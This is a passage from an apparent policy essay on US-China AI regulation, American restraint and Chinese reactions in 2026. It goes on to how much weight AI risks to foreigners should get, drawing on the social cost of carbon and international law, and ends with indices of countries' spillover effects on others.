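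The two Soviet governments also wanted different things. After the failed coup of August 1991, Gorbachev had his own reasons to collect the small nuclear warheads scattered across a disintegrating country, and Bush gave him a public occasion to do it. In the early 1970s, Soviet biologists were telling their leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and a weapons programme would also pay for the biologists' research. US-Soviet relations were also better in 1991, since the two countries had signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that July.

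We cannot know whether inspections would have changed the Soviet response to American restraint in 1969. If Soviet leaders expanded their programme because they thought the Americans were cheating, better evidence of that restraint might have stopped them. But it might have encouraged them if they wanted a secret advantage, by confirming that they were alone. A signal can assure a rival that nobody will exploit its restraint, but this helps only if the rival wants to hold back.

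American restraint deserves less credit in both cases once we consider what the Soviets might have done anyway. The Soviet programme was already decades old in 1969, and Gorbachev might have withdrawn many of his weapons without Bush's speech. We also can't infer how often restraint succeeds from two cases chosen for their opposite results.

AI resembles biological weapons in how little outsiders can see. They can see large data centres but not what runs in them. It is harder to say whether China's leaders resemble the Soviet leaders of 1972 or Gorbachev in 1991.

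### How Beijing has read American policy

Beijing's clearest recent reaction was to a company's proposal rather than a law. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and continued restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Two days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" that used AI safety as cover for containing China.

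A suspicious rival can be expected to read an offer of safety cooperation paired with chip restrictions as an attempt to hold it back, since a cynical leader would also want the follower to slow down and go without chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, says the obvious question from Beijing's perspective is what safety cooperation means if Washington also restricts China's access to computing power.

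American policymakers face a conflict between keeping their lead in AI and convincing China that American restraint is sincere. Chip export controls protect the lead, but they also make the restraint less convincing, because Beijing can explain safety proposals as part of the same effort to hold China back. Relaxing the controls would be a credible signal of restraint because it would shrink the American lead.

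The timing of Amodei's essay may have made Beijing more suspicious. A few days before it appeared, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the September summit with Donald Trump that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI instead of "erecting mutual barriers."

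Chinese scholars made similar complaints around the November summit. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization says in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington needs to address the "negative factors" it has introduced, meaning the new chip-rental rule. He was discussing trade, so his remarks don't show how he would interpret an American safety law.

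Public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. A foreign ministry has reason to call an American proposal a trick even if its officials privately take the danger seriously. Some Chinese officials do seem to take it seriously. The Los Angeles Times also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

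Trump has sent Beijing a fairly consistent message. The day after Amodei's essay, he played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he refused to put brakes on AI, citing the American lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders chaired by Xi in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but had to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's description, in July, of AI development as a "symphony of international cooperation".

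The voluntary White House Accord gave foreign governments little reason to revise their view of American intentions, since the president who presided over it had just ruled out measures to slow AI development. A government determined to win the AI race could have signed the same agreement. Xi's reported remarks on AI in Shenzhen seven weeks later did not mention the accord, but this is weak evidence of indifference because leaders rarely comment on each other's domestic agreements. Foreign officials may take more interest if auditors publish their findings or a company accepts a delay because of them.

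### What the 2026 dialogue has produced

The Chinese and US governments discussed AI during trade consultations before the September summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those consultations as candid and constructive. At the summit, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

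*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes American and Chinese official texts that are almost identical, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the wording.

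Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious aims on 10 November. He expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could reduce risk directly by helping each side's developers find dangers they would otherwise miss. It would also give each government some evidence of how seriously the other tests.

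The main result announced since then concerns weapons. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In that account, he did not mention any exchange of testing methods or say whether the incident channel was working. The Chinese version was vaguer, with Global Times reporting Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

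Part of the new understanding repeats earlier commitments. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva that May. The new understanding goes further if it really covers all major military operations, but compliance would be easy to fake, because a foreign observer can't tell whether an officer considered a target carefully or approved a list that a machine had drawn up. The two governments also give up little by agreeing to it, since generals usually want to stay in command of their own weapons.

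An incident channel could become a better signal as governments use it. A government that reports an embarrassing accident gives up secrecy and exposes itself to criticism, which a cynical government would rather avoid. The American and Chinese governments will learn more about each other from the first serious report than from the agreement to accept reports.

### Whether governments deregulate in response to each other

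Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that competing governments remove safeguards for fear of falling behind, and that each country's rush makes all of them more vulnerable. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed helps national security more than using oversight to remove any risk would.

Abiri has good evidence that Americans use China as an argument against regulation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The moratorium never took effect. That year OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Vice President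 Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the administration pressed allies to deregulate too.

But these warnings are about China's capabilities and ambitions, and an American official could give them whether Chinese rules were strict or lax. Mutual deregulation, strictly defined, requires each side to loosen its rules because the other did. China is a poor example because it kept its security assessments and register of AI services while Washington withdrew federal safety measures, and it proposed stricter export rules in October 2026. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules fits Abiri's argument better, although even there American pressure was only one of several causes.

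Abiri offers another explanation for the American side, that companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. If so, many of the same people would oppose regulation even if China had no AI industry. Better relations with Beijing would then remove one of their arguments without changing what they want.

In these exchanges neither government cites the other's safety rules as a reason for its own, and each has reason to discount the other's. China's tests for generative AI are largely about political speech, so Washington can learn little from them about how China would handle a dangerous model. American safety proposals often come with chip controls, so Beijing suspects their purpose. The two governments respond to each other more directly over exports. After Washington issued the chip-rental rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to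 The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

Critics of unilateral restraint fear that a rival will read it as weakness. The rival's reading depends partly on why it thinks the leader is slowing down. If Chinese officials thought that American companies had slowed because of lawsuits or a shortage of electricity, they would see a chance to gain ground and learn nothing about American intentions. A safety law passed after a public scandal might look similar. Washington could reduce the danger by adopting a limit that lapses after a year unless China adopts something comparable that American inspectors can check. Washington would then show that it is willing to hold back, without promising to do so forever, and would tell Beijing exactly what to do in return, as Bush did with Moscow in 1991.

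A conditional offer can still look like a trick if China has more to lose from the conditions. Data centre inspections, for example, might reveal more about the side that is trying to hide how it gets its chips. Mueller's strategies for preventing attacks on AI projects include reassurance through transparency or shared technology. Sharing technology would be much harder to dismiss as a trick because it gives the rival something useful.

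### Other reasons for China's behaviour

Most of what China did in the autumn of 2026 can be explained without American safety rules. It wanted to stop Washington from tightening chip controls further. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was "Xi's best option" for this, because officials in Beijing blamed the latest curbs on divisions within his administration. The trade truce was due to expire in January, and the two sides were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Agreeing to talk about AI was an easy way to keep those negotiations friendly.

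China's leaders also have domestic reasons to want AI under control. They have regulated the AI-generated content their citizens see since before the Trump administration began. The ruling party also insists on commanding the army, which gives it a reason to want humans in charge of weapons even without an American example.

Beijing agreed to the dialogue while Trump was refusing to slow AI down, so it cannot have made American restraint at home a condition. Two summits are too little evidence to conclude that pressure works better. China did agree to talks under chip controls, and it stayed friendly in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened them. But it was also defending a trade truce, and the effect of the controls can't be separated from the effect of the truce.

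On this record, American domestic safety rules deserve almost no credit under R for China's conduct so far. We can't infer that a stronger signal would also fail, because the federal government has hardly sent one. The best test would be a binding American law that clearly delayed a leading model and came without new chip controls. If Chinese regulators then cited the law when tightening their own tests, or Chinese companies used the delay to speed up, we would have direct evidence of how a rival responds.

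## How much weight risks to foreigners should get

Even an analyst who knew exactly how a law changed risk in every country would have to decide how much the changes abroad matter. The foreign weight, w, is how much a risk to a foreigner counts relative to the same risk to a resident. The domestic scores use a weight of 0 and the global score uses 1, but a government could choose any value in between. At w = 0.2, preventing five deaths abroad counts as much as preventing one at home.

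American officials have already fought over how much weight to give harm to foreigners in climate policy. Like a dangerous AI model, carbon dioxide can harm people in every country, wherever it comes from.

### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the dollar value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies estimated a rule's climate benefit by multiplying this value by the tons of emissions the rule would prevent. They could count damage in the United States alone or worldwide. In a fuel economy rule for 2011 cars, the Department of Transportation used both a domestic value of $2 a ton and a global value of $33.

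The U.S. Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon chose to count damage worldwide in its *Technical Support Document* (2010), with a central estimate of $21 a ton. It did so because American emissions do damage all over the world, and because the United States cannot stop climate change unless other countries cut their emissions too.

The group also estimated the American share of the damage. In FUND, one of its three climate models, the share was about 7–10% with future damage discounted at 2.5 or 3% a year. If climate change cost every country the same fraction of its output, the share would be about 23%, the American share of world output at the time. On these estimates, a ton of carbon dioxide does between $1.50 and $4.90 of damage in the United States. The group called the range "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". FUND leaves out harm that reaches Americans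 indirectly, such as through migration or political turmoil caused by damage elsewhere.

Whether regulators counted global benefits or only domestic ones could decide whether a rule seemed worth its cost. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that its proposed Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon dioxide from power plants, would bring $30 billion of climate benefits in 2030 and cost $7.3 billion. Gayer and Viscusi (2016), in *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits in U.S. Regulatory Analyses*, calculate that only $2.1–6.9 billion of those benefits would go to Americans. The EPA also claimed large benefits from cleaner air, so the case for the plan did not depend on counting climate benefits to foreigners. But even on climate benefits alone, the plan would have broken even with a small weight on benefits to foreigners. If benefits to Americans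 have a weight of 1, the weight needed is 0.02 if the American share is 23% and 0.19 if it is 7%.

### Mandate, reciprocity and altruism

Gayer and Viscusi argue that a cost-benefit analysis should normally cover the people of the jurisdiction that bears the cost. They find the same focus in American statutes. The purpose of the Clean Air Act is to protect "the Nation's air resources", and in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA did not have to consider how its asbestos ban affected people abroad. Gayer and Viscusi know of only one earlier regulatory analysis that counted benefits to foreigners, a 1980 study of uranium mills that included Canadians and Mexicans.

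Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, shows how inconsistently American analyses valued risks to foreigners. They assigned $0 to protecting a Canadian from American ozone pollution, but could justify spending about $4.7 million to protect the same Canadian from American carbon dioxide. Rowell can see good reasons to count foreigners, but thinks each agency must first check whether its statute allows it. She also separates the scope of an analysis, meaning where the effects occur, from economic standing, meaning whose preferences count. For example, an analysis can count a famine in Kenya because an American would pay to prevent it, even if Kenyans have no standing.

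In a 2011 article on the limits of cost-benefit analysis in climate regulation, Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner doubted that agencies could settle questions of distribution between countries and international bargaining, which they saw as political.

In *Think Global*, Howard and Schwartz argue that using the global figure benefits Americans. They estimate that climate policies already in force abroad could bring the United States more than $2 trillion in direct benefits over 15 years. If the United States counted only damage at home, they argue, it would signal to other governments that they can ignore the damage they do to Americans. They rely partly on the finding from game theory that matching a partner's cooperation often works well in repeated games, but concede that economists disagree about which game climate talks resemble.

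Gayer and Viscusi think the full global figure assumes far too much reciprocity. Reciprocity alone would justify it only if each ton cut at home led other countries to cut another 3 to 13 tons. American cuts might instead lead other countries to cut less. Howard and Schwartz cite a model in which imperfect reciprocity comes close to justifying the global figure, but only if each further cut does less good than the one before.

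Howard and Schwartz's survey of other countries is better evidence of how governments behave than of reciprocity. Most countries with a carbon price set it above their own share of the damage, with China, India and Japan as possible exceptions. These governments may give foreigners some weight, or they may want the revenue, as Howard and Schwartz admit. Canada did follow the American method, but Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, so its tax can't have been a response to the American figure from 2010.

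An AI score should count reciprocity under R, because reciprocity gives even a selfish country a reason to act as if it cared about foreigners. Raising w for the same reason would count the benefit twice. The full domestic score also already includes harm abroad that later reaches residents through trade or migration. Most of Howard and Schwartz's argument therefore supports estimating residents' interests properly.

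Altruism is relevant to w because it is concern for foreigners themselves. Gayer and Viscusi accept it as a possible reason to count risks to foreigners, but only at a fraction of full weight, since people spend much more on themselves than on others.

Even if each resident cares only a little about a foreigner, w, the weight on a foreign death relative to a domestic one, can be large because many residents can care about the same person. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. If each of 340 million Americans would pay one cent to prevent a death abroad, the total is $3.4 million, which makes w about 0.26. At four cents each, w would exceed 1. (Americans also care about one another, so a fair comparison would raise the value of a death at home.) But willingness to pay doesn't rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. At a cent per life, saving a million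 foreigners would cost every American $10,000, and few would pay it. Gayer and Viscusi say there is no sound empirical basis for choosing the adjustment, so evidence about altruism cannot yet settle the value of w.

### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. The 2003 version tells them to focus on "citizens and residents of the United States" and to report any effects abroad separately. Gayer and Viscusi complain that agencies broke this guidance by publishing only the global climate figure. Howard and Schwartz reply that the Department of Energy, which accounted for over half of the uses they found, always gave both domestic and global figures.

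According to a notice in the Federal Register, the Biden administration replaced the 2003 text in November 2023. The new version allowed agencies to include effects on foreigners in the main analysis under certain conditions, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. For example, agencies could do so if those effects were a useful proxy for effects on Americans, if counting them might encourage other countries to act, or if legal obligations supported it. Most of these reasons concern American interests, so even the 2023 text did not ask agencies to value everyone equally.

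President Trump's order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (31 January 2025) told the budget director to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on regulatory analysis, and reinstate the 2003 version. Under the 2003 text, an agency analysing an AI rule would put the benefits to Americans in its main total and could list the benefits to foreigners separately. A separate list still takes foreigners into account, because readers can give those benefits whatever weight they like. They can't do that if the agency leaves foreigners out or merges everyone into one number.

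### Equal concern and duties to compatriots

The simplest moral position is that a person's suffering matters equally wherever that person lives. Peter Singer made this argument in 1972 about famine in Bengal, and it implies w = 1. A government can give everyone equal weight and still spend more at home, because officials usually know more about their own country and can do more good there.

Defenders of special duties to compatriots think a government owes its citizens more than efficiency alone would justify. Citizens pay for one another's schools and hospitals and have to obey laws that the state enforces, so the state owes them something in return. This supports a weight below 1 for risks to foreigners, but none of these considerations settles whether it should be 0.9 or 0.1.

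Robert Goodin proposed a middle way in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). In his view, everyone has general duties to everyone else, but people carry them out better if each person has an assigned protector. Hospitals assign each patient to a doctor for the same reason, which doesn't imply that a doctor's own patients are worth more than the others. Goodin sees states as the assigned protectors of their citizens. If a state cannot protect someone, or a refugee has no state, the duty falls back on everyone else.

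Kenya's police can pursue a gang in Nairobi that uses a chatbot for fraud, so on Goodin's account the United States can reasonably leave most of that work to them. But Kenya cannot inspect a laboratory in San Francisco or stop it from training a dangerous model. If only the American government can do so, the division of labour gives it no reason to discount the danger to Kenyans. By this reasoning, w should be low for harms that foreign governments can handle themselves and close to 1 for those that only the country of origin can prevent.

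It also matters whether a country fails to help foreigners or puts them at risk. A mother may pay for her own child's education instead of a stranger's, but she may not raise the money by dumping waste in the stranger's well. Duties to compatriots are a much better justification for helping them first than for endangering foreigners on their behalf. Goodin points out that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than citizens, since they may conscript citizens but not people abroad.

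A single weight for every channel cannot distinguish between putting foreigners at risk and failing to help them. A country whose developers publish a model that criminals use abroad is at least allowing its industry to put foreigners at risk, while a country whose parliament declines to write a law that others could copy is only failing to help. Suppose a law stops developers from imposing 2 points of risk on foreigners, but takes money from a programme that would have protected them from 4 points of risk from other sources. With w = 1 for both, the law counts as a net loss of 2 points. If help gets a weight of only 0.2 and imposed risk keeps a weight of 1, the law counts as a net gain of 1.2 points.

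Some cases are hard to classify. A government that never regulates AI does not build the dangerous model itself, and a rival that speeds up because we slowed down makes that choice itself. People who think responsibility weakens when harm passes through someone else's free choice would give R less weight than H or M. A utilitarian would weight all three equally.

### The duty not to cause harm across borders

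International law puts more emphasis on not harming other countries than on helping them. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another country, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though a private company owned it.

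Later courts and treaties extended the principle to environmental harm in general. States must use due diligence, meaning reasonable steps to prevent significant harm to other countries. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that this duty applies to climate change and sets a stringent standard. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate private companies. It cannot avoid responsibility merely because many other states also contributed to the damage, or use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to delay precautions.

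The opinion isn't binding, and it concerns the environment. But in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the court held more broadly that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. A lawyer could apply that principle to a government that knows a company's AI agents are breaking into foreign computers and does nothing.

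Proof would be harder in an AI case than at Trail, where investigators could examine dead trees, because a catastrophe that hasn't happened leaves no damage to examine. Due diligence is a better standard for AI because a court can ask whether a government took reasonable precautions without waiting for harm to occur.

The duty of reasonable care works more like a minimum standard, so it does not determine w either. A state can meet it and still favour its residents in everything else. An index could check the duty separately by asking whether a government has the power to stop a domestic company from endangering people abroad.

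### When residents share the catastrophe

Even for a shared catastrophe, where w changes only the size of a score, it matters when a government compares the fall in risk with its cost. If a rule lowers everyone's chance of death by Δp and preventing one death is worth V, the benefit is

Δp × V × [n + w(N − n)]

where n is the number of residents and N is the world's population. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Raising w from 0 to 0.1 makes the benefit about 3.3 times as large, and raising it to 1 makes it 24 times as large. For a country of 5 million people, the multiples are about 165 and 1,640.

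The benefit is well above zero even if w is zero, because residents would die too. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, 2023) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied consistently, supports far more spending on preventing catastrophes than the American government undertakes, even without counting foreigners or future generations. The paper uses the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.

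At the $13 million per life used above, cutting the chance that everyone dies by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $4.4 trillion to Americans. A safety rule that cost $5 billion would be worth it for Americans alone if it reduced that chance by about one in 900,000. If foreigners' lives were valued equally, a reduction of one in 21 million would be enough.

For the United States, the case for a cheap safety rule probably depends less on w than on whether the rule reduces risk. Nobody can measure a change in risk of one in 900,000, so a critic could just as easily claim that the rule increases risk by that much because a rival will speed up. The same arithmetic would then count against the rule. Shulman and Thornley's argument is strongest for measures that are unlikely to provoke a rival, such as better defences against pandemics, and weaker for a rule that slows a leading developer.

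Leaving out foreigners also causes problems, because governments that care only about their own residents will do something about shared catastrophes, but too little. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and is worth $5 billion to each of ten countries. No country will pay for it alone, although the ten together would come out $40 billion ahead. Concern for their own residents also gives governments no reason to prevent harm that stays abroad, such as fraud by criminals using an exported model.

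Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations because they want a policy that present voters in a democracy could accept. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive will find their totals too low. But counting future people raises the value of preventing extinction even for a government that cares only about its own country, since its citizens' descendants would never be born.

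### Whose harm AI laws name

Suppose an AI model helps terrorists make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people in Peru. The wording of an AI law determines whether its stated concerns include those deaths.

| Law | Harm it addresses | The deaths in Peru |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Harm to health, safety and rights in the EU, and systemic risks that significantly affect its market | Count as a systemic risk only if the danger also affects the EU |
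| California's SB 53 | Certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | Count in full |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Threats to national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations | Outside the measures if the service is not open to the public in China |

The AI Act gives some weight to harm to foreigners. Its definition of a serious incident includes the death of "a person", with no limit on location. But its ban on certain uses of AI covers only systems sold or used in the EU, so a European company can export a system that it is banned from selling at home. Human rights groups criticised this gap during negotiations over the law.

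SB 53 has no such limit on where the victims live, although a state legislature passed it. This doesn't prove that California's legislators valued Peruvians and Californians equally, since they may simply have seen no need to say whose deaths they meant. Including foreigners also costs developers very little in this case, because testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons is the same whoever the victims are.

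The Chinese measures are the narrowest of the three. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore build a chatbot only for foreigners and avoid the safety assessment under these measures, though other Chinese laws might still apply.

### Whether regulators may count foreigners

Even officials who want to count foreigners may lack the authority. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the Department of Energy had acted reasonably when it counted the global benefits of efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators. But courts then gave agencies considerable leeway to interpret ambiguous statutes, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, and the decision began to affect lower-court rulings in 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies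 Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026). The 2010 working group justified its choice by saying that the relevant statutes were usually ambiguous, but an American AI regulator would be unwise to rely on statutory ambiguity today.

This is a good reason for Congress to say in an AI statute whether harm abroad counts, but not a reason to set w at zero. The 1991 asbestos ruling held that the EPA was not required to consider foreigners, but it did not forbid the agency from doing so. An outside organisation that scores national regimes doesn't need legal permission to consider them.

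Accountability is a more serious problem. Residents bear the burdens of a rule and can vote out the government that adopted it, while foreigners do neither. That helps explain why officials neglect foreigners, but it doesn't make harm to foreigners less bad. If anything, people without a vote need more protection from decisions that endanger them.

But officials who answer only to residents may also misjudge what foreigners want. An American regulator might restrict an open model to protect Kenyans who would rather have the cheap tool and accept the risk. Gayer and Viscusi argue that anyone who counts benefits to foreigners must also count costs to them, and losing access to a useful model is such a cost.

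The Clean Air Act offers one model for giving foreigners a say. If American pollution endangers people in another country, that country can take part in public hearings on how to control it, provided it gives the United States essentially the same rights. An AI statute could similarly let foreign governments comment on American AI rules if they let American officials comment on theirs. Regulators would still have to weigh the comments, but they could publish the weight w at which a rule breaks even and let legislators decide whether to give foreigners that much weight.

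## How existing indices measure a country's effects on others

Giving weight to harm done to foreigners is of little use without an estimate of that harm. Researchers outside AI have tried to compare countries' effects on one another for more than two decades. Some add up the damage a country's consumption does abroad, some grade its government's policies, and others combine how lax its rules are with its share of a world market.

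### The International Spillover Index

The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a group of universities and research institutes that works with the United Nations, publishes the International Spillover Index every year alongside its main ranking, the SDG Index. The SDG Index measures how close each country is to meeting the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending poverty and protecting the oceans.

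The Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026) describes a spillover score made up of 13 indicators in three groups. *Understanding and Measuring International Spillovers* (2025), a background paper for the Dutch foreign ministry, lists the indicators in an earlier and slightly longer version:

- Impacts embodied in trade, such as the greenhouse gases, deforestation and fatal accidents at work that result from making a country's imports.
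- Economy and finance, such as tax havens, profits that multinationals shift abroad, and aid to poorer countries.
- Security, which covers exports of major weapons and support for the United Nations.

The network converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100. A country scores 100 if it meets a target, such as zero emissions, or matches the average of the top five countries where no target exists. It scores 0 if it is among roughly the worst 2.5%. In between, the score is

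100 × (x − worst) / (best − worst)

If an index sets the best value for greenhouse gases emitted in producing a country's imports at zero and the worst at 10 tonnes per person, a country with 4 tonnes scores 60 out of 100. Countries with 10 and 20 tonnes both score 0, so the second could halve these emissions without raising its score.

The overall score is a simple average of 13 indicators, so going from worst to best on any one of them adds 7.7 points, whether it concerns plastic waste or weapons. Ten of the 16 indicators in the Dutch paper's list concern trade, so trade counts for more than finance and security together.

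The next table shows some results from the SDG Index's *Spillover Rankings*, which use the 2024 edition, alongside the main index for 2026. The 2026 figures come from *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026).

| Country | Spillover rank, 2024 (of 167) | Spillover score, 2024 | Main index rank, 2026 (of 169) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1 | 98.7 | 142 |
| Madagascar | 2 | 98.7 | 154 |
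| India | 27 | 95.7 | 94 |
| China | 81 | 90.3 | 49 |
| Finland | 139 | 67.2 | 1 |
| Sweden | 144 | 63.4 | 2 |
| United States | 148 | 61.9 | 45 |
| Netherlands | 162 | 47.8 | 19 |
| Singapore | 167 | 28.5 | 59 |

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the network revises its indicators and data. Greece scored 70.8 in 2024 and 68.7 in 2026, according to To Vima, but we can't tell from those scores whether Greece began to do more harm.

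Poor countries lead the ranking mainly because their people buy few imports. Most of the indicators are measured per person, and a family in Sierra Leone buys far less foreign steel, beef and electronics than a family in Singapore. Sierra Leone's government did not have to adopt any policy for the country to come first. If incomes there doubled and people bought more from abroad, the country's score would probably fall even if its laws stayed the same.

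The trade indicators also leave out how imports benefit the exporting country. A Dutch customer who buys a shirt from Bangladesh adds to emissions there but also helps pay a worker's wages. Statistics Netherlands publishes indicators on well-being "elsewhere" that treat imports from poor countries as broadly beneficial and list their environmental footprint separately. It doesn't combine the two into one score, so readers can see both effects.

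### Why the countries that top the main index do badly on spillovers

*The Unsustainable Development Index*, a 2026 preprint, compares the two SDSN indices across 108 countries and finds a rank correlation of −0.82 for 2025. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated. France, Finland and Sweden score high on the main index and low on spillovers, while Madagascar and the Comoros do the opposite.

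The two indices also share indicators, which makes the result more striking. The *Europe Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) says that all 15 indicators in its European spillover index also count towards the main one. A country that does a lot of harm through its imports therefore loses points in both, which should push the correlation up. The preprint also finds a correlation of 0.89 between spillover scores and scores for the goal on responsible consumption, but this is less impressive because three of the spillover indicators in the Dutch paper belong to that goal.

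The preprint argues that rich countries owe part of their success to consumption that harms people elsewhere. For example, pollution from making their imports damages people's health in poorer countries, which lowers those countries' scores on the main index. This is plausible, but the preprint does not estimate the size of the effect, and a correlation across countries can't show it. Richer people live longer and also import more, so income probably explains much of the correlation, and cleaner imports would not necessarily shorten Swedes' lives.

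The preprint also criticises the main index for averaging scores, which lets a country make up for any shortfall on climate with an equal gain on industry. When the preprint instead penalises countries that score below 95 on climate or 80 on responsible consumption, the median high-income country drops 19 places and the correlation with spillover scores weakens to −0.38. Finland is below both thresholds, at 75 and 63, but stays first because it does so well on other goals. A stricter version, in which good scores elsewhere cannot make up for missing a threshold, reverses the correlation to +0.51.

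SDSN already acknowledges the problem of offsetting. Its dashboards rate a country on each goal by its two worst indicators instead of its average. It gives the 17 goals equal weight because the experts it consulted could not agree on which mattered more. It also advises readers to ignore differences of two or three places in the main ranking and treat only differences of about ten as meaningful. These precautions are sensible, but governments are unlikely to mention them when publicising small gains in rank.

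### Who is responsible for the water in a shirt

Suppose Mali grows cotton, Bangladesh sews it into shirts, and people in the Netherlands wear them. Production-based accounting assigns the water to Mali and Bangladesh, where farmers and factories used it. Consumption-based accounting assigns it all to the Netherlands. The first method is useful to a government that wants to regulate its own farms and factories, and the second shows what its residents' demand causes elsewhere. The difference can be large. According to the *Europe Sustainable Development Report 2026*, which counts emissions from making the EU's imports, more than 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions arise abroad.

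Researchers usually do consumption-based accounting with a multi-regional input-output model, a table of what each industry in each country buys from every other. Say the Dutch spend €100 on shirts, and each euro of shirts takes €0.30 of Malian cotton. If cotton uses 2 cubic metres of water per euro and sewing uses 0.1, the Dutch account for 60 cubic metres in Mali and 10 in Bangladesh. For thousands of industries that buy from one another, the same calculation is

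f(I − T)⁻¹y

where y is what residents buy, T is the inputs each industry needs per euro of output, f is the harm per euro of output, and I is the identity matrix.

The model covers whole supply chains but uses industry averages. If a Dutch retailer switches to a Malian cotton farm that uses half as much water, the Netherlands' footprint may not change, because the table contains one figure for all Malian cotton. *Understanding and Measuring International Spillovers* describes two more detailed methods. Life-cycle assessment follows a single product and can distinguish between technologies, but the analyst has to stop somewhere along the supply chain. Material-flow analysis follows a commodity such as soy between countries, sometimes in great geographical detail, but it works best for raw or lightly processed goods.

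The same paper compares six sets of measures from SDSN, Dutch agencies and the OECD. They rely on three main approaches, which answer different questions:

| Approach | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption-based accounting | How much harm abroad goes into what residents buy? | Uses averages and looks backwards |
| Bilateral tracing | Which country's demand causes harm in which other country? | Needs detailed trade data, which companies may keep secret |
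| Policy scoring | Does the government have ways to notice and reduce harm abroad? | Does not measure the harm |

SDSN and its partners use bilateral tracing in their Global Commons Stewardship Index, which covers shared resources such as the oceans and the atmosphere. Its 2024 edition separates 24 indicators of harm at home from 15 of harm abroad. The OECD's policy score is based on governments' answers to 24 survey questions, such as whether they assess the effects of new policies. It is the only forward-looking measure of the six, but it covers just 26 countries. As with the comparisons of AI regimes described earlier, a country could get full marks for arrangements that accomplish nothing.

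A country's measured effect on others can depend heavily on whether it is held responsible for goods that it imports and then re-exports. In 2020, the land needed to produce Dutch imports was about 13 times the area of the Netherlands, but just under four times without re-exported goods. Re-exports therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the total.

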